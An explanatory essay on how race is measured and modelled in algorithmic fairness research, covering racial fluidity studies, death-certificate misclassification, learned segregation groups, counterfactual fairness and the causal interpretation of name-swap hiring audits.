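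Researchers who accept this argument may prefer to study racism directly. As an example, Hanna and colleagues cite a survey by Rashida Richardson and others, which covered thirteen American jurisdictions that used predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will be involved. In nine of them, the software used data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. This was a reason to distrust the forecasts even before comparing them across racial groups.

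The National Academies similarly recommend "racism-conscious" research in medicine. Doctors have long adjusted the results of lung function tests by race, a practice connected to the false belief that Black people naturally have weaker lungs. Leaving race out, which the National Academies call a "race-neutral" approach, could hide the effects of discrimination on health. A racism-conscious researcher would instead measure forms of discrimination, such as residential segregation, and ask how they affect patients.

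Hanna and colleagues accept that studying racism usually requires some measure of race. To show that a police force is biased, investigators generally have to compare how it treats different racial groups, and they need the same kind of information later to see whether a reform has worked.

Their two proposals are also in some tension, since a table of dimensions makes it easy to keep treating race as a set of personal traits. Observed race fits the relational view best because it depends on the observer as well as the person observed. The relational view mainly affects how researchers interpret a disparity. They would take it as a reason to examine how institutions treat people, not as a fact about what a group's members are like.

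### Race-like categories learned from segregation

Benthall and Haynes think designers face a dilemma even if they interpret racial data carefully. A system that ignores race will reproduce existing inequality. A system that uses official racial categories may help correct that inequality, but it also reinforces the categories, which people created to rank one another. They propose that software find segregated groups without using racial labels.

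Their method starts with a list $x_j$ of yes-or-no facts about each person $j$, covering physical features, social class and national origin. The software combines these facts for each neighbourhood $i$. One simple way is to take averages:

$$X_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j \text{ in } i} x_j,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of residents. The software then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the combination of features that varies most, to see how the neighbourhoods differ. Each feature gets a weight, and a person's score is the sum of the weights for the features they have. People whose scores are above a threshold form one group, and the rest form the other. These groups then take the place of $A$, the protected attribute, in a fairness test.

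Suppose a city has four neighbourhoods of equal size, and the software knows three facts about each resident.

| Share of residents | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin | 90% | 80% | 20% | 10% |
| Low income | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Left-handed | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The method gives dark skin a weight of about 0.91 and low income about 0.40. Left-handedness gets zero because it does not vary between neighbourhoods. A dark-skinned resident scores 1.31 with a low income and 0.91 with a higher one, while a light-skinned resident with a low income scores 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 divides residents by skin colour alone, but a threshold of 1 puts dark-skinned residents with higher incomes in the same group as light-skinned residents. The method finds a pattern of segregation, but someone still has to choose the threshold that separates the groups.

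Benthall and Haynes also suggest a version based on social networks, in which the software looks for features that distinguish some pairs of connected people from others. Either version could adapt as a population changes, and might reveal forms of segregation that no official category describes. They had not built or tested the system. They acknowledge that its groups may not match recognised races, in which case critics could say it fails to address racial inequality. Checking for a match would require the racial labels the method is meant to avoid, as well as sensitive information about everyone's appearance, class and origins.

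Hanna and colleagues also want to choose a measure that suits a particular inequality, but they do not want these categories to replace race. People still use race to sort one another, and a system that measures something else can miss the effects of this sorting. For example, a police officer deciding whom to search does not know anyone's segregation score. Unless the learned groups closely match the people officers see as Black, a comparison based on them can misstate the gap in searches, just as self-classification did.

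They also doubt that categories based on where people live would work equally well for schools, jobs and criminal justice, since race affects people differently in each. And they expect people to interpret race-like categories as race, whatever the designers intend. Geneticists have warned the public not to read genetic ancestry as race, but customers of DNA testing companies still do. If the same happened here, the system would reinforce racial categories, which Benthall and Haynes designed it to avoid. Their method seems more useful as an additional measure for studying segregation than as a substitute for the dimensions that Roth describes.

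## What happens to findings when race is measured differently

The earlier examples of police searches and loan decisions were invented, so they show only that the choice of measure could matter. To find out how much it matters in practice, researchers need several race labels for each person. They can then check how often the labels disagree, whether people with conflicting labels are unusual in other ways, and which label best predicts a given outcome.

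### Interviewers' labels over twenty years

The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth has followed 12,686 Americans who were aged 14 to 22 in 1979. At the end of nearly every interview until 1998, the interviewer recorded the person's race as "white", "black" or "other", so some people have 17 records of their observed race. Respondents also chose their own origins from a card with 28 options in 1979 and answered the standard federal race question in 2002.

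*Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States* (Saperstein and Penner, 2012) found that 6% of the interviewers' racial labels differed from the person's label at the previous interview. One in five people had at least one change. One person was labelled Black in the first five records, white in the next two, Black in the eighth and white in the last nine. Interviewers recorded sex at the same point in the interview, and those entries changed only 0.27% of the time, so carelessness alone probably does not explain the changes in racial labels.

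The changes in recorded race also seemed to be related to social status. Penner and Saperstein first reported this in *How social status shapes race* (2008), using unemployment, prison and poverty. The 2012 paper added marriage, education and other measures of status, and used a regression to compare people whose race had been recorded the same way at the previous interview. Those who had ever been unemployed for more than four months in a year had 25% lower odds of being recorded as white at the next interview and 39% higher odds of being recorded as Black. The results for prison and poverty were similar. Interviewers recorded race after hearing about each person's work, income and family.

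A large percentage change in odds can be a small change in probability. Cutting the odds by 25% lowers a probability of 96% to about 95%, and the observed figures were similar. Among people with a white label and no history of long unemployment, 96% of those who stayed in work were labelled white in the next record, compared with 95% of those who lost their jobs. Several misfortunes together had a larger effect. For a married father in an inner city whose last label was white, the model predicts a 96% chance of another white label. If he is instead unmarried and poor, and has been in prison and out of work, the chance is 85%.

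If status affects racial labels, it also affects measured disparities. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in Group 1 are unemployed, as are 10 of the 100 people in Group 2. Interviewers relabel four unemployed people from Group 2 as Group 1, and four employed people from Group 1 as Group 2. The unemployment rates become 24% and 6%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 18, although nobody's employment has changed. Saperstein and Penner would not call the larger gap an overestimate, because that assumes the first set of labels was correct. They argue that inequality helps to produce racial categories as well as the other way round.

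Researchers in Brazil have long described something similar as "whitening". Saperstein and Penner cite the sociologist Edward Telles, who found that interviewers are more likely to whiten high-status, dark-skinned Brazilians than those Brazilians are to whiten themselves. The income gap between white and non-white Brazilians should therefore look larger when interviewers assign the labels than when people label themselves. Labels change much less often in the United States than one would expect in Brazil.

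### Could random mistakes produce the same pattern?

In 2016 two groups of sociologists challenged these results. Richard Alba, Noura Insolera and Scarlett Lindeman argued that most of the changes occurred among Hispanic and mixed-race people. They concluded that non-Hispanic whites and Blacks "exhibit very little fluidity", as quoted in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Former Visiting Scholars Saperstein and Alba in American Journal of Sociology*.

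The data support them on this point. *Still Searching for a True Race?*, Saperstein and Penner's 2016 reply, reports that 87% of people who gave a Hispanic origin in 1979 had at least one label that differed from their usual one, compared with 8% of everyone else. Although Hispanic people were only about 16% of the sample, they made up two-thirds of those with inconsistent labels. The interviewers' form had no Hispanic category, so the labels for many of these people changed between "white" and "other". Changes between those two labels make up 84% of the changes in the 2012 paper, while changes between white and Black make up only 12%.

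Rory Kramer, Robert DeFina and Lance Hannon raised a more serious objection. They argued that random mistakes in recording race could create a false link between status and changes of label. Gullickson, a friend of Saperstein and Penner who has written a paper with Saperstein, used a simulation to explain why in *Racial Fluidity, Social Status, and Measurement Error*. The simulation has 10,000 people, a tenth of whom belong to a disadvantaged group with 20% unemployment. The rest have 10% unemployment. Nobody changes race, but 1% of the labels in each of two records are wrong.

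| First label | Second label | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | Advantaged | 10.0% |
| Advantaged | Disadvantaged | 10.9% |
| Disadvantaged | Advantaged | 10.8% |
| Disadvantaged | Disadvantaged | 20.0% |

Among people first labelled "disadvantaged", nearly all of those who get the same label again belong to the disadvantaged group, so 20% of them are unemployed. Those who switch are mostly members of the advantaged group whose first label was a mistake, so only about 11% are unemployed. A regression comparing those who switch with those who don't will therefore show that people with jobs are more likely to become "advantaged", although having a job affected nobody's label. In the simulation, unemployment appeared to raise the odds of a disadvantaged label by about 49% on average. Saperstein and Penner had found 39% for the interviewers' labels.

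Kramer and his co-authors ran a similar test on the survey's own data and got effects as large as the published ones. Saperstein and Penner replied that the test put mistakes into only one of the two records. They repeated it with mistakes in both, at the same rate as the real changes in the data. The table compares their actual estimates with those that random mistakes alone produced. The figures are log odds, so a larger number means a stronger link with being Black.

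| Experience and label | Actual estimate | Average from random mistakes alone | Simulations in which mistakes gave a larger estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, person's own answer | 0.76 | 0.37 | 2% |
| Poverty, person's own answer | 0.83 | 0.42 | 3% |
| Prison, person's own answer | 0.27 | 0.22 | 44% |
| Unemployment, interviewer's label | 0.32 | 0.33 | 54% |
| Poverty, interviewer's label | 0.35 | 0.36 | 61% |
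| Prison, interviewer's label | 0.32 | 0.30 | 43% |

Saperstein and Penner conclude that the pattern is not simply a product of measurement error, which is a reasonable reading of the first two rows. But in simulations that treat every change in the data as a mistake, the assumption most favourable to the critics, random mistakes could account for the whole link between status and an interviewer's decision to call someone Black, and for 85% or more of the link with being called white.

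Saperstein and Penner also removed isolated changes, such as a single "other" in a run of "white", because these are the most likely to be mistakes. They made up about 22% of all changes, and removing them made little difference to most of the results. However, this check does not address people whose race interviewers repeatedly found hard to classify.

A better test is to compare each person only with themselves at other times, using what statisticians call a fixed-effects model. Gullickson found that random mistakes do not bias this comparison, though they make it less precise. When Saperstein and Penner used it in their reply, most of the effect on interviewers' labels disappeared:

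| | Comparing different people | Comparing each person with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewer records white, after long unemployment | −2.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Interviewer records white, after prison | −4.3 points | −0.8 points |
| Person identifies as white, after prison | −8.7 points | −4.7 points |
| Person identifies as Black, after long unemployment | +1.9 points | +0.8 points |

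Both effects on people's own answers are statistically distinguishable from zero, but neither of the two remaining effects on interviewers' labels is. Saperstein and Penner point out that these models have little statistical power, and that 28 of their 32 estimates for unemployment were in the direction they expected. But the estimates come from overlapping subgroups of the same sample, so they are far from independent.

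In *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, Hannon and DeFina (2016) reanalysed an earlier paper by Saperstein and Penner, focusing on imprisonment. Of the 620 people the survey had interviewed in jail or prison at least once, 61 were recorded as white in a smaller share of those interviews than of the interviews before their first imprisonment, and another 61 in a larger share. Saperstein and Penner replied that they had found an effect of arrest in a different survey, where men who reported an arrest were more likely to be recorded as Black later, even in a fixed-effects model.

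The best evidence that status can affect how people see race comes from an experiment by Jonathan Freeman, Penner, Saperstein and others. They showed people the same faces with either a business suit or a janitor's overalls, and asked them to click on "white" or "black". People were more likely to choose "black" for a face above overalls. Even when they chose "white" for such a face, their mouse moved closer to the "black" box on the way. In interviewers' records, though, the effect seems to be small, and Saperstein and Penner's early estimates probably overstated it.

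### Race on death certificates

On American death certificates, a doctor or funeral director usually enters the person's race, judging by appearance or asking a relative. Noymer, Penner and Saperstein (2011), in *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates*, compared 22,905 certificates with a 1993 survey of people who had known the deceased, mostly next of kin. The two sources disagreed about race in only 1.1% of cases overall, but in 8.8% of those where the certificate listed the person as American Indian.

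Noymer and colleagues looked at causes of death that Americans associate with particular groups. In the official statistics, American Indians were 2.6 times as likely as white people to die of cirrhosis or chronic liver disease, and Black people were 6.6 times as likely to be victims of homicide. Among people whose relatives gave the same race, those who died of liver disease had 2.9 times the odds of being recorded as American Indian on the death certificate, and homicide victims had 2.4 times the odds of being recorded as Black. Adjusting for region, occupation, income and other differences raised these odds ratios to 3.5 and 4.4.

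Noymer and colleagues suggest that stereotypes about who dies in which way influence the officials. Random mistakes could again be part of the explanation. If some relatives ticked the wrong box, the cause of death would still help predict the race on the certificate, because it is correlated with the race that other people saw. Researchers cannot compare each person with themselves, because nobody has a second death certificate with a different cause.

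The effect on the homicide statistics was small. Noymer and colleagues estimate that relatives would have given a different race for 204 (1.6%) of the 12,937 victims whom the official figures counted as Black.

Statistics on American Indians are less reliable. According to *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*, comments from funeral directors in North Carolina suggested that they record someone as American Indian only if there is an obvious sign of tribal membership. Death rates combine death certificates with census counts, so recording a person's race differently in the two sources can distort the rates. *The Contributions of Selected Diseases to Disparities in Death Rates* describes the resulting error as minimal for white and Black Americans but possibly substantial for American Indians.

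Suppose that 1,000 people who were recorded as American Indian in the census die, 100 of them from cirrhosis. Their death certificates record 90 of those 100 as American Indian, but only 630 of the other 900. The official death rate would be 28% too low, because it would count only 720 of the 1,000 deaths. Cirrhosis, a disease that fits a stereotype of American Indians, would appear to cause 12.5% of the group's deaths instead of 10%.

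### Answers that change between censuses

People's own answers change too. In *America's Churning Races*, Liebler, Rastogi and colleagues (2014) linked the 2000 and 2010 census records of about 162 million people and found the 9.8 million changed answers mentioned earlier. According to N-IUSSP's *Think race and ethnicity are permanent?*, 97% of people recorded as non-Hispanic white in either census were recorded that way in both. The figure was 53% for non-Hispanic American Indians and below half for multiracial groups. Much of this movement doesn't show up in census totals, because the number of people leaving a group was often close to the number joining it.

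Much of this change probably comes from people who never had one settled answer, or from a different member of the household filling in the form, rather than from shifts in identity over ten years. The Census Bureau interviews a sample of households again soon after each census, and the share of people who had a different race in the second interview was 4% in 1990, 8% in 2000 and 6% in 2010. The linked records show about the same amount of change over a whole decade. The comparison is rough, since the linked records are not a representative sample and also count changes in Hispanic origin. Still, if steady shifts in identity were the main cause, a decade should produce far more change than a few weeks or months.

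The race people report can also depend on where they are asked. Liebler and colleagues cite a study in which 12% of adolescents reported one race at school and another at home.

Some people's recorded race changes because the question changes. In the youth survey, 57% of people who in 1979 chose an origin that was neither European nor Black identified as white in 2002. The 1979 card asked about origin or descent and did not list "white". The 2002 survey asked about race, with a separate question on Hispanic origin. Someone who considered himself both Cuban and white could have answered both surveys consistently and still be counted in the 57%. In Britain, *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* reports that 23% of people in the "Caribbean" and "African" groups changed category between the 1991 and 2001 censuses, while white people's answers were stable.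 The 2001 form added mixed categories, which gave some people in those groups a new option.

Counts can also change when officials code answers differently. The US census counted 9.0 million multiracial people in 2010 and 33.8 million in 2020. For 2020, the Census Bureau added space for people who ticked "White" or "Black" to write in their origins, and it coded more of what people wrote. It could then count someone who ticked "White" and wrote in a Latin American origin as both white and "Some other race". The bureau attributed the changes in the racial figures largely to the new design and coding, so the counts don't show that the number of Americans who see themselves as multiracial almost quadrupled.

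Changes in how people identify distort comparisons between groups most when the changes are related to the outcome. In their 2016 reply, Saperstein and Penner followed 1,398 people who had reported a Hispanic origin in 1979. The odds of still identifying as Hispanic in 2002 were 36% higher for those who had been unemployed for a long time and 46% higher for those who had received welfare. If successful people are more likely to leave the category, those who remain will look poorer than the original group. Random mistakes in the 1979 answers could create some of this pattern, but it also appeared among people with a parent or grandfather born in a Spanish-speaking country.

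How success relates to racial identification may depend on the kind of success. *What Race Am I?* describes research in which Latinos with higher incomes were more likely to call themselves white, while education was increasingly associated with identifying as Latino. An auditor comparing white and Latino borrowers could therefore find that changing the race question affects the income gap and the education gap differently.

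### Testing a race label for reliability and validity

The dispute over the youth survey was partly about what counts as a mistake. Kramer and his co-authors blamed much of the inconsistency on a flawed set of categories. Gullickson thinks a label is mistaken only if it fails to record what the person filling in the form meant at the time. On that view, an interviewer who sincerely labels the same person "white" one year and "other" the next has made no mistake. But if nothing about that person has changed, the label is still unreliable, and an auditor who uses it will get unstable results.

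The reliability of reported race varies widely between racial groups, so a single figure for a whole dataset is not very informative. In 2000 the Census Bureau ran a follow-up survey that tried to reach the same person who had answered the census. Liebler and colleagues report that 97% to 98% of white, Black and Asian respondents gave the same answer again, compared with between 55% and 78% of American Indians, Pacific Islanders and people of "Some other race". About 40% of those who had reported several races did so again.

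The formula from the search example gives a rough estimate of the effect on an audit. Suppose a lender asks for race on its own form and rejects people who give one of the less stable answers 20 percentage points more often than everyone else. An auditor who has only their census answers would find a gap of about 11 points if 55% of those answers match the form, and at most about 16 points if 78% do. For a group with 98% agreement, the gap would be between 19 and 20 points. An audit could miss much of the harm to a small group while measuring the harm to a large one fairly accurately.

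Convergent validity means that two observers who see the same person in similar circumstances should agree on that person's race. Self-classification need not match observed race, because the two are different constructs. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if both labels come from the same source. The funeral director may have asked the same relative who later answered the 1993 survey, so the 1.1% disagreement on death certificates may understate how often the certificates are wrong.

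Tests of predictive validity can mislead if the race label was recorded after the outcome. An official who knows that a man died by homicide may be more likely to record him as Black, and the label will then predict homicide partly because homicide influenced it. In the youth survey, interviewers' race labels were related to reports of crack cocaine use in some cases where the interviewer heard the answer, but much less where the person wrote it on a confidential form. Saperstein and Penner call this result preliminary because they had not had time to explore fully how it varied between survey years.

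Prison records carry the same risk. According to *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived*, a new prisoner and a prison official negotiate a racial category from a list that differs between prisons, and the official's choice prevails if they disagree. The official already knows that the person is a prisoner, so a researcher studying who goes to prison would do better to use a label recorded before the arrest.

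## Whether race can be treated as a cause

Comparing racial groups shows whether they fare differently, but a rejected job applicant may want to know whether the employer would have made the same decision if the applicant's race had been different. To answer that, a researcher has to treat race as a cause and say what a change of race would involve. A white version of a Black applicant might have the same school, address and work history, or might have led a different life from birth. Philosophers and statisticians disagree about which comparison to make, and some think no such comparison isolates the effect of race.

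### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. To apply this definition, a researcher needs a causal model, a set of equations for how some facts about a person affect others. In one of their examples, an insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to drive red cars, although they are no more aggressive than anyone else:

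> race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

If the model changes a driver's race, aggressiveness stays fixed because no arrow leads from race to it. The choice of car may change because race affects it. The definition therefore holds fixed only the things that race does not cause.

Suppose that $A$ is 1 for drivers in Group 1 and 0 for drivers in Group 2, that $U$ is a driver's aggressiveness, and that a driver's liking for red cars is $X = U + 2A$ (the numbers are invented). For a driver in Group 1 with $X = 5$, the calculation has three steps:

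1. Infer the hidden fact from the visible ones: $U = 5 - 2 = 3$.
2. Change $A$ from 1 to 0.
3. Recalculate the rest: $X = 3 + 0 = 3$.

An insurer that charges $100 for each point of $X$ would charge this driver $500, but would have charged $300 if the driver had belonged to Group 2. The price is unfair even though the insurer never looks at race. If the insurer instead charged $100 for each point of $X - 2A$, the price would be $300 in both cases, but the insurer would have to know the driver's race.

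In general, let $\hat{Y}_g$ be the prediction a person would get if the model set their group to $g$. For someone in group $a$ with other recorded traits $x$, the prediction is counterfactually fair if

$$P(\hat{Y}_a = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid x, a)$$

for every prediction $y$ and every other group $a'$. Both sides start from the same evidence about the person. The left side keeps their actual group, $a$, and the right side changes it to $a'$. Any prediction based only on things that race does not affect will pass.

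The equations contain assumptions that cannot be tested with any data. The red car model assumes that a driver's $U$ would be the same in either group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) describes models in which the same person's $U$ may differ from one group to the other. Such a model can fit the same data, even data from an experiment, because nobody ever observes the same person in both groups. A score that measures how far each person is above or below the average of their own racial group can satisfy demographic parity under both kinds of model, but it may be counterfactually fair only under the first kind. Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, quotes its advice to treat such models as provisional.

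### Can anyone change a person's race?

The statistician Paul Holland limited causes to "things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments". This excludes race, because nobody can assign a person to a race the way a doctor can assign a patient to a drug. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) contrasts this position with that of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed the kind of causal model that Kusner and colleagues use. Pearl accepts purely hypothetical changes, so he can say that the moon's gravity causes the tides even though no experimenter can move the moon.

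There are many ways to change someone's race, so even a hypothetical change has to be specific. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses an imaginary experiment that alters a fetus's genes. The resulting adult might have led such a different life that they never applied for the job, so researchers would learn nothing about the employer. Changing the applicant's appearance on the day of the interview would be a different experiment with a different result.

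Weinberger thinks the important question is whether race can vary separately from a person's other characteristics. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about them, researchers could not tell whether race caused an outcome or was merely a sign that the outcome was likely.

### Is race separate from its effects?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argues that the causal approach misunderstands what race is, and so would be wrong even if people could change race. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) develops the argument by examining modularity, the assumption that each arrow in a causal graph is a separate mechanism, so that a researcher can change one without changing the others.

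Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and to believing that the Pope is infallible. Modularity implies that if all Catholics started going to synagogue on Saturdays instead, being Catholic would still mean what it means now and have the same other effects. But Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. They call this relation constitutive, like the relation between a water molecule and its atoms.

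They apply the argument to a well-known study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. Pearl's graph separates two effects of sex:

> sex → choice of department → admission
>
> sex → admission

To isolate the direct effect, a researcher imagines changing applicants' sex but not their department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society. In a world without that association, "male" and "female" would be different categories, so a researcher may learn little about discrimination in our world from the effect of sex in that one.

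They also argue that racial and sexual discrimination matter because of the social arrangements that make race and sex important. If an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, the decision is unfair but seems unlike racial or sexual discrimination. That would change if schools and families routinely steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. A graph that reduces sex or race to a bodily trait leaves out these social arrangements.

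This objection is stronger against counterfactual fairness than against a test of one employer. Counterfactual fairness needs a graph of how race affects schooling, housing and much else across a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher can vary such features for a single person, for instance by telling an employer about a Catholic who skips Mass, but they deny that this separates the effect of Catholicism from the effect of attending Mass.

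A related problem is that some supposed effects of recorded race also influence it. *The Social and Statistical Construction of Race* compares people whom the Freedman's Bank recorded as having the same light brown skin between 1865 and 1874. Those who were wealthier or could read were more likely to appear as white or "mulatto" in the 1870 census. A causal graph with an arrow from race to wealth therefore needs another from wealth to race, but these graphs do not allow loops. A researcher could remove the loop by dating each variable, and "race" would then mean a particular record made at a particular time.

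### Which alternative person?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that statements about what would have happened if someone had been of a different race are often too vague to be true or false. They imagine that a bank refuses a mortgage to Nora, a Latina woman who earns $40,000, but would have approved it if she had earned $60,000. If Nora had not been Latina but had still earned $40,000, the bank might still have refused. If she had instead had better opportunities and earned $60,000, the bank would have approved the mortgage. Kasirzadeh and Smart think that choosing the right comparison depends on values as well as facts.

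Whether race can be treated as a cause also depends on what race is. They consider three theories: race is biological, race does not exist, or race is socially constructed. They argue that counterfactual fairness probably requires the biological theory, which they reject. If race does not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is socially constructed, they doubt that it can be changed separately from the struggle against injustice that gives the concept its purpose. This last step is weak, because citizenship is also socially constructed, yet it makes sense to ask whether a government would have deported someone if they had been a citizen.

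Kasirzadeh and Smart also describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything else about the person the same, but the definition does not require this. Kusner and colleagues would let Nora's income change if race affects income. They would still need to estimate by how much, and the complaint about vagueness applies to that estimate. Kasirzadeh and Smart sensibly advise developers to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, and what they are holding fixed.

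### A hiring audit that changes only the name

The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published a well-known experiment on hiring discrimination in 2004. They sent employers fictional résumés, randomly giving each one a stereotypically Black or white name, and employers called back the applicants with white names more often. Researchers have since tried similar name swaps on language models.

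Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names using birth certificate data and a survey of how people perceived each name. Maurice and Jerome were disproportionately African American names, but respondents did not perceive them that way, so the researchers left them out.

An employer could pass this audit and still fail the test of counterfactual fairness. The audit holds qualifications fixed, whereas changing an applicant's race in Kusner and colleagues' sense might also change the applicant's schooling and experience. They mention narrower versions of their definition that count only some of the paths from race to the decision. The audit tests the path that does not go through qualifications, so using it as a test of discrimination assumes that employers may fairly consider qualifications.

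Nobody doubts that an experimenter can change a name. The disagreement is over what a gap in callbacks has to do with race.

D. James Greiner and Donald Rubin (2011) proposed studying the effect of perceived race instead of race itself. The employer is then the subject of the experiment, and the treatment is the employer's belief about the applicant's race. The applicant's schooling and work history precede this belief, so a researcher can hold them fixed. The audit then shows what happens when an employer thinks an applicant is Black, and the researcher has to measure observed race as the employer judges it from a name. On this view, it was right to leave out the name Jerome, because employers may not have taken a Jerome to be Black.

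In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that perceiving someone's race involves more than registering a category. They cite an experiment in which people were more likely to see a shove as violent if the person shoving was Black. So an employer who interprets each résumé in light of the applicant's race may not see two applicants with identical résumés as equally qualified.

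The same problem arises when researchers study prosecutors. Gaebler and colleagues (2022) found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates, and concluded that perceived race had little effect. But a prosecutor may know that the police arrest Black people more readily, and so give less weight to a Black arrestee's earlier arrests. Whether prosecutors should do this is a moral question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that equal charging rates for similar files are evidence of fairness only if prosecutors ought to treat such files alike. They accept many of the conclusions that researchers have drawn from audits, but they want researchers to defend the moral assumption openly.

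Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, suggest dividing race into parts, such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood and name, and studying those that can change. A researcher can show people a racial cue or compare members of one racial group who differ in some trait. The audit estimates the effect of one of these parts, the name.

This approach requires the researcher to choose a trait to measure, and the choice can change the findings. Wasow and Sen (2025), in the lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite research from Haiti, where most people identify as Black and skin tone explains more economic variation than racial categories do. In Guatemala, the categories matter more. A study of skin tone measures phenotype, which is one of Roth's six dimensions of race. Names are not among the six, and a name affects an employer mainly through observed race.

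Weinberger objects that Sen and Wasow do not explain why experimenters choose some names over others. If a name counts as part of race because it is more common among Black people, Jerome should have been as good a choice as any, but the experimenters rejected it because employers might not infer race from it.

Weinberger proposes that the audit changes a signal of race without changing race itself. For comparison, a buyer may pay more for a painting because it is authentic. A researcher can't test this by turning a forgery into an original, but can label an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. The label affects the price only because people normally rely on such labels to tell originals from forgeries. Similarly, a name on a résumé affects employers' decisions because they use it to infer race. The audit changes the name to one the applicant might plausibly have had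 if they had been of another race.

This also lets Weinberger answer Kohler-Hausmann, who describes a society in which ordinary people step off the pavement for Royals, recognisable by their purple capes. A test for discrimination needs to show only whether passers-by treat Royals differently, and putting a cape on a commoner would show that, even though it would not explain why the society ranks people as it does.

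Weinberger's approach requires the researcher to measure both the race that society assigns to a person and the race that an employer infers from the signal. If an employer rejects a white applicant after mistaking them for Black, the applicant might not count as a victim of racial discrimination under this approach. Greiner and Rubin's approach would count the case, which seems closer to what people mean by discrimination. Their approach also suits the audit better in one respect, because a fictional applicant has no race beyond what the employer infers. Weinberger's approach is more useful for applying the result to real job seekers, since it requires evidence that real names carry the same information.

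The method works best when the experimenter controls every signal. In 2017 academics restaged a debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump using actors of the opposite sex, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male "Clinton", who smiled a lot. People judge a man's smile differently from a woman's, so this reaction does not show that voters had ignored Clinton's sex. The experimenters could have changed the smile, but then they would have had to decide whether to change every other gesture too. Experiments on race face the same difficulty when they use in-person job interviews.

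| View | What the gap in callbacks shows | What the researcher has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Race matters by a path other than qualifications | The race label in the data, and everything race affects |
| Perceived race | Employers respond to thinking an applicant is Black | Observed race, inferred from the name |
| Bundle of sticks | Employers respond to one racial cue | The chosen trait, here the name |
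| Signal of race | Race affects hiring through the information in a name | The race society assigns, and observed race |
| Constitutive objection | Employers treat applicants differently, which is discrimination if they ought to treat such résumés alike | What employers believe about an applicant when they perceive race |

### Names also signal class

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite several studies in which distinctively Black names led people to make assumptions about an applicant's social class or criminal record. Employers in the audit may therefore have been reacting partly to class.

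If a name chosen to signal race also changes beliefs about class, this is a flaw in the experiment under Greiner and Rubin's approach only if those beliefs are separate from the perception of race, rather than part of it. On Sen and Wasow's account, the name may have changed two components of race at once. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would say that, for Americans, assumptions about poverty are part of perceiving someone as Black. Weinberger admits that manipulating signals of race cannot settle the matter, because an experimenter has to distinguish race from class before choosing the names.

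A further audit could add names associated with poor white families. If employers called these applicants back as rarely as those with Black names, class would be a plausible explanation for the gap. This result would not refute Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, since employers could still be assuming that Black applicants are poor because they are Black. Either way, applicants with Black names lose interviews that equally qualified applicants get.

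### Several effects of race

Recent work has tried to avoid a yes-or-no answer to whether race is a cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) treats race as a summary of lower-level features that people could in principle change, so race can be a cause without being separate from the features that constitute it. The modeller has to state which features make up race and how they combine, and critics can dispute those choices. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* argues more cautiously that it is reasonable to withhold judgment, because race often violates the conditions for inferring that something is a cause.

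Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that both Sen and Wasow and their critics wrongly assume that a causal effect must hold everything else equal. Let $y(r, v)$ be a decision-maker's response to a person of race $r$ with other traits $v$. Race $r$ is 1 for Black and 0 for white. The all-else-equal effect gives both groups the same mix of other traits, $p(v)$:

$$\sum_v p(v)\,[\,y(1,v) - y(0,v)\,].$$

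The within-race effect gives each group the mix that is typical of it, $p(v \mid r)$:

$$\sum_v p(v \mid 1)\,y(1,v) \; - \; \sum_v p(v \mid 0)\,y(0,v).$$

Suppose an employer ignores names but calls back 12% of applicants from a rich neighbourhood and 8% from a poor one. The all-else-equal effect of race is then zero. If three-quarters of white applicants and one-quarter of Black applicants live in the rich neighbourhood, the callback rates are 11% and 9%, so the within-race effect is −2 percentage points. One randomised experiment can estimate both effects if it varies names and addresses together.

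Leavitt illustrates the difference with a French study that tested for discrimination against Muslims. The researchers gave all the applicants Senegalese origins and varied only their religion. This isolated the effect of religion, but the study didn't include Muslims of North African origin or Christians of European origin, the groups that the French debate is mostly about.

The choice also mattered when Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. The all-else-equal effect was indistinguishable from zero, while the within-race effect was positive. Both estimates can be right because they measure different effects.

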